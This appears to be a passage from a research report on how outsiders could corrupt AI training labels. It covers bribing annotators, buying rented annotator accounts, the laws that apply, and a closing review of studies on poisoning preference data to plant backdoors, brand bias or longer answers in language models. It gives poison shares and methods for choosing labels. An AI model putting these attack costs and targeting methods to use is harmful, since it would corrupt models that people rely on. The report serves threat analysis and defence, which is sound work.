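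The argument about pay is that the same person would accept a smaller bribe in a worse job. It does not depend on whether poor people are less honest than rich people in the same situation, or on evidence of public corruption in particular countries. To the extent that Falk and Brown relied on such evidence from four poorer countries, it is fair to object that their hypothesis casts suspicion on poor people, and on those countries in particular.

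Van Veldhuizen's experiment randomly assigned some Amsterdam students to low pay, and those students accepted nine out of ten bribes. Because the assignment was random, the result supports the argument about pay without implying anything about poor people's character.

The best-known international test of honesty is *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn and colleagues. Research assistants in 40 countries handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to employees at places such as banks, hotels and post offices. About 40% of employees emailed the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51% did when it held the equivalent of about $13. The rate rose with money in 38 of the 40 countries. Someone who cared only about the cash would have been less likely to write when the wallet held money, so for many people the discomfort of feeling like a thief evidently outweighed the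 money.

Response rates in the study varied widely between countries, and many of the lowest were in poorer countries, including Kenya. But whether someone emails the owner is an imperfect test of honesty. A later replication in China found that many people who never wrote to the owner had kept the wallet safe. National averages also cannot separate the effects of poverty from those of trust in strangers or office routine.

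In a more direct comparison, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put envelopes addressed to someone else through the doors of rich and poor households in one Dutch city (*Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?*, 2017). Rich households returned more of them. Once the researchers accounted for financial pressure and the greater value of money to the poor, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

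A vendor that blamed bribery on poor people's character might stop hiring in Nairobi or Manila. That would put many honest people out of work, and the vendor would still employ students in Europe who risk little by taking a bribe because they do not mind losing their accounts. It might also monitor its remaining workers in poor countries more harshly, which could create some of the resentment that makes a bribe easier to accept.

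## Anonymous accounts and the option of buying one

The bribes discussed so far require an outsider to persuade an existing annotator to cheat. On open platforms, the outsider may be able to skip this step by buying or renting an account that has already passed the platform's identity check and submitting false labels through it.

### The market for annotator accounts

Platforms such as Outlier pay according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or the United States earns far more than one registered in India. Workers in poorer countries therefore want to use Western accounts, and people who have them can charge for access. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found Facebook posts offering accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Some people sell accounts outright, while some verified owners rent theirs out, letting someone else do the work and splitting the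 pay with them.

Two reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, went undercover to see how this worked. Posing as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. Someone called Felix wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and said he got ten new accounts a day this way. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for photo ID. They then tried to buy an account from "Rehan", who wanted $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After they paid, he demanded another $30, which they also paid. When he demanded $50 more, they gave up, having lost $100 and received nothing.

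For a second test, they posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who offered 40% of an Outlier account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. One man from India tried to sell him access to an Indian account for $25. The other six who replied were from Kenya, where Remotasks had a large operation until March 2024. One of them called 40% "not bad" but said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out why.

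The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told them that it had started banning significantly more people. The checks have also drawn objections over privacy. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier's data collection that October, which Scale AI rejects.

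This evidence comes from a few chats with strangers who had reasons to exaggerate. If Felix's claim is true, he could replace the 40 blocked accounts in four days, but nobody has verified his claim or the number of blocked accounts. The reporters never obtained a working account, so they did not show that an outsider can buy one. The evidence for renting is better, because two of the Kenyans sent images from Canadian and Italian accounts that they said they had recently worked on.

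Renting accounts is also common in other gig work, which makes these claims more believable. *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (Morris, 2025) describes a similar trade in drivers' accounts. Experts told AlgorithmWatch that families sometimes share one account, and that people in South America sell valuable accounts to pay off debts. Many of those involved only want to earn a living, but an outsider with worse intentions could use the same market without standing out.

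### What a usable account costs

Rehan's $70 looks too low a price for a real account, and the offer turned out to be a scam. At $35 an hour, ten hours of work in the first week would bring in $350. A buyer who gave 40% of that to a hired worker would keep $210, three times the purchase price. An owner would be unlikely to sell such an account for $70 unless they expected a ban or a lack of tasks.

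Older prices for accounts on Upwork, a general freelancing site, are probably closer to the cost of an account that works. In July 2019 Comparitech, a technology review site, examined more than 280 posts on a forum where people trade accounts. Sellers asked $1,330 on average, but the accounts marked as sold averaged about $610. Some owners offered to rent out their accounts for several hundred dollars a month. The $610 figure is uncertain because anyone could mark a post as sold. Many of these accounts also came with years of good reviews, which a new annotator account would lack.

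Prices in other account markets depend heavily on how hard an account is to create. When Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues advertised for freelancers to open web accounts around 2011 (*Dirty Jobs*), Hotmail accounts cost less than a cent each, while Craigslist accounts that required a phone number cost $4.25. Mantzarlis found more than 2,000 accounts for sale in one WhatsApp group over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235 (*How much does a TikTok account cost?*, 2026). An annotator account needs a real person's identity and tax details, so it should cost more than the cheapest of these.

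### How accounts cap the price of a bribe

An outsider has no reason to pay an annotator more than it would cost to get the same labels through a bought account. The weekly cost of that alternative is

K/n + L − y

where K is the full cost of obtaining one account that works, n is the number of weeks before the vendor bans it, L is the weekly cost of labour, and y is the weekly pay that the account brings in.

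K includes failed purchases and the time it takes to qualify for projects. If one offer in four is genuine and each costs $70, the outsider spends $280 on average to get a real account. Qualifying might take 12 unpaid hours, as John's training for Outlier did, which at $5 an hour adds $60 and brings K to $340. If a real account instead costs $610, as in Comparitech's data, K is $670. Suppose the account gets ten hours of work a week at $15 an hour, and whoever does the work takes half. L is then $75, and y is $150 if the vendor pays in full.

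| Cost of a working account (K) | Weeks before a ban (n) | Weekly cost if the vendor pays | Weekly cost if it withholds pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $340 | 10 | −$41 | $109 |
| $340 | 2 | $95 | $245 |
| $670 | 10 | −$8 | $142 |
| $670 | 2 | $260 | $410 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the cost depends heavily on how quickly the account is banned and whether the vendor pays for the labels first. A negative cost means the account earns more than it costs, so the vendor would in effect be paying for the sabotage. That could happen if vendors pay for work they should reject. According to Futurism, which cites documents obtained by the magazine Inc., contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for Google with gibberish and false information between March 2023 and April 2024. Many were paid anyway, and some returned after Scale AI had caught them.

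In the earlier example, which included moral cost, the lowest acceptable bribe for a week of false labels was $29 for the poorer worker and $304.50 for the better-paid one. If an account would produce a similar number of labels, buying one is cheaper than bribing the better-paid worker in every case except the last, where the ban comes quickly and the vendor withholds pay. Bribing the poorer worker is cheaper than buying an account unless the account earns back its price. Raising annotators' pay would therefore make an attack more expensive only until the bribe reached the price of an account, after which the outsider would buy an account instead.

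An outsider who buys an account and does the labelling also knows that the malicious labels were given, whereas a bribed annotator may take the money and label honestly. Buying carries less risk of exposure too. In the earlier example, approaching fifty annotators gave a 64% chance that somebody would report the attempt. People who sell accounts are already breaking the platform's rules, and the buyer doesn't have to tell them what the account is for.

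An outsider who hires someone else to label loses part of this advantage, because that person must either agree to cheat or be deceived. But a hired worker risks less than an ordinary annotator, since the account and the name on it belong to somebody else, and a ban would cost the worker only their share of the account's future earnings.

Bribery still has an advantage over buying accounts in large schemes, because bribed annotators each have their own habits, devices and work histories, while one person or team may be behind all the bought accounts. The Kenyan manager's losses suggest that a platform can find many such accounts together. If platforms ban accounts in batches, an outsider who needs many cannot estimate the total cost by multiplying the price of one.

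The cap is also weaker outside the open platforms. A buyer cannot take the place of someone who works in a supervised office in Nairobi. Mercor interviews applicants on camera and checks their backgrounds, so getting a false expert onto its projects should cost more than buying an Outlier account. The difference is hard to estimate, but North Korea has tried to get past similar checks in other kinds of remote work.

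### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed thousands of its citizens in remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names, mostly to earn money for the state. All nine security officials interviewed for Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) said that every Fortune 500 company they had met had hired at least one of these workers by mistake. This is the impression of people who sell or provide security rather than a count, but prosecutors have documented large networks.

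The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes a website, run by Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv, that sold and rented identities to overseas workers for use on freelance platforms. He managed as many as 871 identities, and his clients got work at 40 American companies. In an earlier notice, the department called the identities "stolen or borrowed", so some owners may have lent theirs willingly. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Didenko to five years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. If all of that came from sales and rent, it would be about $1,600 per identity, but some of it may have been his clients' wages.

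Some of these workers pay a helper a fixed fee. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, charged North Korean workers a total of $176,850 and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison, according to Fortune (2025). Others split the earnings with the account's owner. Heiner, a researcher with the cybersecurity group Security Alliance, examined the instructions that North Koreans sent to people whose freelance accounts they wanted to use, and found that the owner usually got 20%. The Kenyans who talked to "Tudor" would have given the owner 50% to 60%, presumably because many people there were competing for a few Western accounts. An outsider who wants the labels more than the wages could outbid both groups by offering the owner a larger share.

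The comparison with annotation has become closer over time. The FBI's October alert, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), describes North Koreans who win a job and then hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do it for a fraction of the salary. The employer thinks it has hired an American, the freelancer may not know that North Koreans are involved, and the North Korean keeps the difference. The FBI also says that North Koreans look for helpers among people in financial difficulty. Rented annotator accounts work in much the same way, although nobody has shown that a government is behind one.

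Two searches of news coverage, which were far from exhaustive, found no report of a North Korean working in data annotation. An alert that the FBI published with other governments in July 2026 says North Koreans seek work developing websites, mobile apps, software and blockchain applications. These jobs generally pay better than annotation, and North Korea mainly wants the money. But it is widening its search. According to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*, the security company Huntress has seen applications for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing. Expert annotation at $30 to $50 an hour would suit the same applicants.

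Even if North Koreans did start annotating, they would have a reason to label well, since they could lose the account and its income for bad work. The fraud is evidence that a government can keep large numbers of people in remote jobs for years without the employers' knowledge, despite arrests. It is much weaker evidence about whether any government wants to corrupt training data. The FBI describes North Korea as the only country that devotes state-level resources to this kind of employment fraud, so a rival government would have to build such an operation or rent part of one.

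### Who does not know whom

Account renting leaves the vendor unsure who is working, and the developer knows even less. Some supply chains are less structured than Outlier's. The Decoder describes Chinese AI companies whose subcontractors run annotation in Kenya through WhatsApp groups, where workers label up to 26,000 videos a day. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, said such chains make accountability nearly impossible. In the bribe formula, anonymity lowers s, the chance that a caught worker suffers any penalty beyond dismissal, because the vendor may ban an account without learning who used it.

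Anonymity also makes bribery harder for the outsider. Suppose a scheme needs ten people on a project that employs 200 of a vendor's 10,000 annotators, and the outsider cannot tell who those 200 are. The outsider would have to recruit about 500 annotators at random to get ten on the project. Bribes of $9 each would then cost $4,500 instead of $90. If one person in five accepts, the outsider has to approach 2,500 people, and at a 2% reporting rate about 50 of them would report it. Buying accounts would not solve the problem, since 500 of them at $340 each would cost $170,000.

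The outsider could ask people what they work on before offering money, but the answer may not be much use because projects can end within days. 科技迷M reports that Katya, the Mercor worker who knew the developer only as "the client", had been on her first project for two days when managers paused it. They then cancelled it, and her next job was to assess a chatbot's conversations with real users. A briber who had paid her to falsify labels on the first project would have got two days of work.

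However, client secrecy often fails. Contractors who reviewed chatbot conversations through Outlier and a similar platform, Alignerr, knew which projects were for Meta and could compare them with other clients' projects, according to Fortune (2025). Reporters have also traced data tasks through YouTube videos and forum posts in which workers helped one another with confusing assignments, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. One of the Kenyans who replied to "Tudor" sent images that included project names.

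The worst known lapse was by a vendor, Scale AI. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that it kept project files for Meta, Google and xAI in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider found 85 of these documents, with thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other material, and outsiders could edit some of them. If the editable documents included a project's instructions, someone could, without paying anyone, have changed the rules for every honest annotator on that project, though workers might have questioned a strange new rule.

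Secrecy protects against narrow attacks much better than broad ones. An outsider who wants one developer's model to mishandle one subject has to find the few people who label that subject, and may need inside information to do it. Someone who wants chatbots in general to favour a product or a government can falsify the labels on any relevant tasks they get, without needing to know whose model those labels will train.

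## Which laws reach an annotator or a briber abroad

A vendor that catches a bribed annotator can close the account and keep any unpaid earnings without having to prove anything in court. It could also sue for breach of contract, but the legal fees would probably exceed what most annotators could ever pay. Only criminal prosecution could lead to a penalty far larger than the bribe, and whether prosecution is possible depends largely on where the annotator lives.

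### Where a private bribe is a crime

Legislators wrote many anti-corruption laws with public officials in mind, and some of these laws don't cover a private contractor at all.

Kenya's bribery law seems to cover annotators who take bribes. The official text, Kenya Law's *Anti-Bribery Act* (2017), applies to private businesses as well as public bodies. A person commits an offence by agreeing to take money for doing a job improperly if others expect them to do it in good faith or impartially, which seems to be true of annotation. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 5 million shillings (about $39,000), or both. A court can add a fine of five times what the offender gained or what somebody else lost. For a $9 bribe, a fine based on the gain would be $45, but one based on the loss from a damaged model could be millions of dollars, which no annotator could pay.

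The Act also requires anyone in a private company who knows of or suspects a bribe to report it to the anti-corruption commission within 24 hours. Failing to do so is an offence. If staff in a Nairobi labelling office know this, a briber who approaches fifty of them risks more reports than the 2% rate in the earlier example implies. It is less clear whether the duty covers a freelancer who works from home for a foreign platform.

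India's main anti-corruption act does not punish bribes between private parties, according to Ladoia, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Anti-Corruption 2026*. A minister at the Ministry of Home Affairs once told parliament of a proposal to make such bribery an offence under the old penal code, which India has since replaced. Prosecutors can sometimes use more general offences instead. An employee who takes a bribe and knowingly leads the company into a loss-making transaction may be guilty of cheating, and the company's payment for deliberately false labels is arguably such a transaction. Criminal breach of trust fits less well because it requires the misuse of entrusted property. According to AZB & Partners (2023), the law firm where Ladoia and colleagues work, prosecutors could also use the broad definition of fraud in the Companies Act.

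The Philippines has a similar gap. A review by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2013) found that private-sector bribery was a crime there only when a private person conspired with a public officer. In *Unlocking progress* (UNODC, 2023), the office's country manager still listed private-sector bribery among the challenges for legislation. *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Compliance in Asia (Part 6)*, by two lawyers at a Japanese firm (井浪 and ヴィラリカ, 2026), says the country has no overarching anti-bribery law.

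The United States has no general federal ban on private bribery, but several states ban it. According to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025*, a guide for lawyers, federal prosecutors enforce these state laws through the Travel Act, which covers illegal schemes that cross state or national borders. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this use of the act in 1979, in a case about an employee who stole a Louisiana company's geological data for a promised share of the profits.

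### Whether a false label is a computer crime

Computer-misuse laws mostly apply to people who break into a system or change data without permission. An annotator has permission to log in and enter labels, so liability under these laws depends on whether that permission covers labels the annotator knows to be false.

Kenya's computer fraud offence largely avoids this problem. It applies to anyone who dishonestly makes an unlawful gain, or causes someone else an unlawful loss, through "any input" of data, according to Sheriaplex's copy of the *Computer Misuse and Cybercrime Act No 5 of 2018* (2018). The maximum prison term is again ten years. Kenya revised the Act in November 2025, but a 2026 handbook for police and prosecutors from Kenya's Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions still lists computer fraud as an offence.

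The Philippine cybercrime law punishes "unauthorized input" of data that causes damage, if the person had fraudulent intent, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The penalty is lower if the damage has not yet happened. Elsewhere the law defines acting "without right" to include going beyond one's authority. A prosecutor could argue that the vendor authorised only honest labels. The annotator's lawyer could reply that the annotator gave the judgement the vendor asked for, and that a bad judgement is poor work rather than a crime.

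India's Information Technology Act raises the same difficulty. Section 43, quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society, requires compensation from a person who alters information on a computer or does something that "diminishes its value or utility", but only if they acted without the owner's permission. Another section makes the same conduct a crime if it is dishonest or fraudulent, with up to three years in prison.

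In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed one part of federal computer-crime law when it overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that misusing permitted access does not count as exceeding it. Wire fraud looks like a better fit for false labels, because a bribed annotator deceives the vendor into paying for work the annotator knows to be worthless.

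### Bringing a case across a border

In 2020 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington announced charges against six people over an alleged scheme to bribe Amazon staff, some of whom were abroad (*Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, 2020). The charges carried maximum sentences of five to twenty years. One defendant, Nishad Kunju of Hyderabad, had allegedly taken bribes as a seller-support worker and then left to bribe his former colleagues.

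Judges had sentenced all five defendants based in the United States by September 2023, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Three got between 10 and 20 months in prison, and two got probation with home confinement. Kunju, the only defendant whom the prosecutors' announcement describes as having taken bribes, was still a fugitive. Another IRS notice says that Amazon fired some of one organiser's contacts in India. A worker in Hyderabad who followed the case might conclude that the main risk was losing the job, although police in that city later arrested a former Coinbase support agent. Indian authorities do sometimes act, at least when a large company has lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

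The United States has extradition treaties with Kenya, India and the Philippines. Such treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a request based only on private bribery could fail in India or the Philippines. Prosecutors would have to present the case as fraud. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or Iran, so a briber who stays in one of those countries is unlikely to be punished by an American court.

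The reach of American law over bribes paid abroad is also unsettled. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Decision Clarifies Scope of Honest Services Wire Fraud Statute* (2025) describes an appeal court's ruling, in a case about bribes for football broadcasting rights, that a federal fraud law covers foreign commercial bribery. The government then decided to drop the prosecution, and the Supreme Court set the ruling aside in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *FIFA Bribery, Money Laundering Ruling Vacated by Supreme Court*, 2026).

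Subcontracting makes a prosecution even less likely. The developer suffers most of the harm, but the vendor has the work records and knows the annotator's name, if anyone does. To report the crime, the vendor would have to reveal to its client that it sold false labels. The evidence may also be gone before anyone investigates. Philippine law requires service providers to keep connection and subscriber records for only six months unless the period is extended for a case, while a label's effect may not appear until the developer releases a model many months later.

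Intent would be hard to prove from the labels alone, since a careless annotator could have chosen the same answers. The best evidence is the payment and any messages about it, which neither the vendor nor the developer is likely to have. A Kenyan prosecutor who charges bribery and can prove that the annotator agreed to the deal does not need to show which labels were false. An Indian or Philippine prosecutor who relies on fraud would probably have to show that the annotator knowingly entered false labels, and in some cases that the labels caused a loss.

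### A rare sentence adds little to the price

The formula for the lowest acceptable bribe includes legal punishment as q × s × F, where q is the chance that the vendor catches the worker, s is the chance that a caught worker is punished, and F is the cost of the punishment. The annotator who earned $100 a week would accept $9 if guilt and legal penalties were zero. Ten years in prison would cost this worker $52,000 in wages. If the vendor had a 5% chance of catching the worker, and one caught annotator in 10,000 received that sentence, the lowest acceptable bribe would rise by 26 cents. Prison is much worse than the loss of wages, but even if it were five times as bad, the bribe would rise by only $1.30.

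Losing a week's pay would raise the bribe an annotator demands by more than the threat of prison does, because prosecutions are so rare. If the vendor withholds $100 from half of the annotators it catches, the bribe rises by $2.50. If one caught annotator in a hundred received the prison sentence, the lost wages alone would add $26, almost quadrupling the bribe.

In the formula, doubling the sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of receiving it, but real people seem to respond more to the chance. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He attributed most of the effect to the chance of being caught, which is closer to q than to s in the formula.

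Harsher penalties can deter some crime. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that the threat of at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence reduced arrests for serious crimes by 17% to 20% among Californians who faced it. That is a modest effect for such a long sentence, even in a place where police and courts regularly enforced the law.

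An experiment by Benjamin Olken is closer to workplace corruption. In more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some and left it unchanged in others. Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Annotation is harder to audit than road building, because nobody can measure an annotator's sincerity the way an auditor can dig up a road and measure the gravel.

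A few well-publicised prosecutions might still deter more annotators than the formula predicts. In van Veldhuizen's bribery game, a tiny risk of punishment also seemed to deter more people than the formula would predict. Workers who hear of a conviction may overestimate their own risk or learn that falsifying labels for money is a crime.

### When the state does the recruiting

All these laws depend on the annotator's government wanting to stop the bribery. If that government is organizing the bribery, local police are unlikely to help, and refusing may be more dangerous for the worker than agreeing.

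China is the usual example because of its 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave American regulators a legal opinion from the firm Zhong Lun arguing that Chinese law does not let the state order companies to plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording matters less than whether a company could realistically refuse, and he doubted that it could.

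Neither side was discussing data annotation. Handing over a client's files is an obvious way to support intelligence work, but falsifying labels goes further, and Article 7 does not mention sabotage. If Clarke is right, though, a vendor in China could not rely on that distinction for protection.

A state could corrupt more labels by compelling a vendor than by bribing an annotator, who controls a small share of the labels and has to get them past the vendor's reviewers. A compelled vendor could change the instructions for a whole project, tell reviewers what to approve and choose which labels to deliver. The state would not need to find corruptible workers or pay each of them. But a vendor that sends bad data could lose all its foreign clients, and many of its staff might notice what it was doing.

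*Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) found that the United States and China largely use separate annotation industries, which limits American developers' exposure to Chinese vendors. Exceptions include Sapien, a vendor headquartered in San Francisco that employs many of its annotators in China.

### The 2025 white paper and what followed

Sapien is one of the examples that Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, used in a white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. The paper advises the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and describes three risks:

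- A foreign rival could invest in an American annotation company and gain access to its data and to AI developers' trade secrets.
- American developers could come to depend on companies that a rival controls, which could cut off their data or poison it.
- Those companies could outcompete American ones and dominate the world market.

Hovde wants to require foreign investors in American annotation companies to notify CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Extending this requirement to every such investment would need a rule change, but Hovde thinks new guidance could be enough to cover companies whose data is relevant to national security or critical infrastructure. Hovde also wants the Commerce Department to use its powers over technology supply chains to stop American developers from buying from annotation companies controlled by rival countries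 when the danger is serious.

Developers need varied data, so Hovde does not want to exclude foreign suppliers in general. Hovde considers foreign participation healthy if the suppliers have more to gain from a good reputation than from doing a government's bidding, and if the United States does not depend on a foreign supplier for any critical kind of data. If Indian companies keep growing, Hovde would rather they depended on American customers than on Chinese ones, because the United States could then press them to improve their security. Hovde also warns, in discussing the third risk, that cutting American companies off from foreign partners could leave those companies without data from some regions.

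These proposals concern who owns or controls a company, so they would do little about an outsider who bribes individual annotators at an American-owned vendor. Hovde does not discuss such bribery. Hovde also cites no case in which a foreign-controlled vendor poisoned data, so that risk is inferred from what such a company could do.

A year later, the American debate had turned to the sale of American training data to China. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, wrote in September that "virtually no laws" govern American data companies' dealings with Chinese AI developers. The six largest Chinese developers reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with these companies. The Justice Department began restricting bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China in 2025, but its rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so much of what AI developers buy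 is exempt. Dagher wants to extend the rule to training data. China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting exports of their own training data.

None of these measures would check the labels that American developers receive, but Dagher points to an existing reward scheme that might help with bribery in a few cases. It rewards people who report violations of the emergency-powers law behind US sanctions with 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. An annotator might qualify by reporting a bribe from a sanctioned buyer, but would not by reporting one from an ordinary company.

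## How many bad labels an outsider would need

The number of annotators an outsider must bribe depends on how many false labels it takes to change a model. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by corrupting part of a dataset, training a model on it and comparing the result with a model trained on the original. The share of labels they had to falsify ranged from under 1% to half, depending mainly on what they wanted the model to do and how freely they could choose the labels.

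### The first experiments

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who plants a backdoor that makes a chatbot obey any harmful request containing a secret cue. Rando and Tramèr used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Their data came from a set of about 42,500 comparisons, published by Anthropic, in which annotators picked the less harmful of two answers.

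The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the labels (212) falsified, that figure fell to about 43% when the cue was present and did not fall when it was absent. The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the labels (roughly 2,100) were false, although 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one topic. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF can work despite some false labels because it already has to work with labels from annotators who disagree, and they think 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

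Their imagined annotator wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied one who can only change labels. To make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost users more because companies often charge by length, they reversed 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 330,000 safety comparisons and trained LLaMA-7B on the result. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts when they chose the labels carefully, and on 57% when they picked at random from the suitable labels. The careful choice was also less conspicuous because it raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random picks.

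An advertiser or a government might want a chatbot to praise or criticise something. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether false labels could make Google's FLAN-T5 models do this for six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The researchers added 3,500 false comparisons to a dataset drawn from Reddit (1% of its size) and 2,000 to one from Anthropic (4.6%). They counted an attempt as successful if, after three rounds of training, at least a tenth of the answers mentioned the subject in the desired tone and the share was rising. Eighteen of 24 attempts succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts to produce praise, at least 95% of answers mentioned the subject, which a developer would easily notice.

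An annotator who only picks between two answers would struggle to copy this attack, because the added comparisons contained new answers written to mention the subject. The chatbot also learned to imitate those answers directly. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the chatbot already mentioned the subject in more than about 5% of its answers.

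In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models by poisoning 3% of Anthropic's comparisons so that a cue would make the model mention a brand or a political subject. The average increase in mentions ranged from under one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. A briber who doesn't know which model the labels will train might therefore get a large effect or almost none for the same money.

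Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. The curve they fitted suggests otherwise for very small shares. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Tesla, it is roughly

ln(f) = 143r − 7.4

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla when the cue is present and r is the poisoned share. With no poisoning, f is 0.06%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raises it only to 0.07%, and 1% raises it to about 0.26%. At 3% it reaches 4.5%.

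### Knowing which labels to falsify

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the harmful-answer backdoor with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that doesn't use a reward model. They used the same Anthropic data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they picked labels at random, they again needed to falsify 4% to 5% of them. But 0.5% was enough when they first trained a copy of the model on the clean data and used it to find the most influential comparisons. GPT-4 rated the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers 3.4 out of 5 for harmfulness after 212 false labels chosen this way, about the same as after eight times as many chosen at random.

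A briber could rarely target the most influential comparisons. They would need the whole dataset with its honest labels, and then control over those comparisons, which may be spread among many annotators. The most influential comparisons also differ between models. Llama 2 shared almost none with the other two models, so a briber who guessed the wrong model could lose the advantage.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the fewest reversed labels that would have the same effect as a given attack. Starting from the 5% of labels that Wang and colleagues' method reverses, they cut the number of reversals by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of 161,000, though on the larger dataset the answers also lengthened less. At best, the share of labels reversed fell from 5% to about 3.5%.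 This method also assumes that the attacker can see the labelled data.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO in which each reversed label pushes the model by a fixed amount, at most 2β, where β is a training setting. If the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target with a total force g, the attacker needs at least g/(2β) reversals to cancel that pull, however carefully they choose which labels to reverse. Sometimes no set of reversals works, because the attacker can only reverse comparisons already in the dataset.

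### Why the aim matters

Making a model worse in general takes the most bad labels, because honest annotators contradict them on every subject. To make a model more harmful without a cue, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to falsify 25% of the labels when they chose the most influential ones, and 50% for the same effect when they chose at random. They called even 25% impractical in the real world.

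If an outsider wants to bias a model on one topic, only the honest labels on that topic counteract the bad ones. Honest labels do even less to counteract a backdoor, because honest examples don't contain the cue that triggers it and so don't train the model to behave well when the cue appears. The outsider still needs enough bad examples to teach the model what the cue means.

Some behaviours are also easier to change than others. When Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of another dataset, the cue reduced helpfulness by 21% to 58%, depending on the model, but reduced honesty by less than 12% in every model.

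### Does the share or the number matter?

Most of these studies report the share of the data that was poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that the absolute number matters more. The study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a cue. A hundred were not enough. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

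An attacker can poison web text without bribing an annotator, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result applies to annotators who write these example answers. It may not extend to preference labels, because they don't show the model exactly what to write.

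The evidence on preference data is mixed. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single chatbot user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. In one test, they mixed 100 malicious ratings about false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. A 7-billion-parameter model then chose the false claim in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect, perhaps because they were about other topics.

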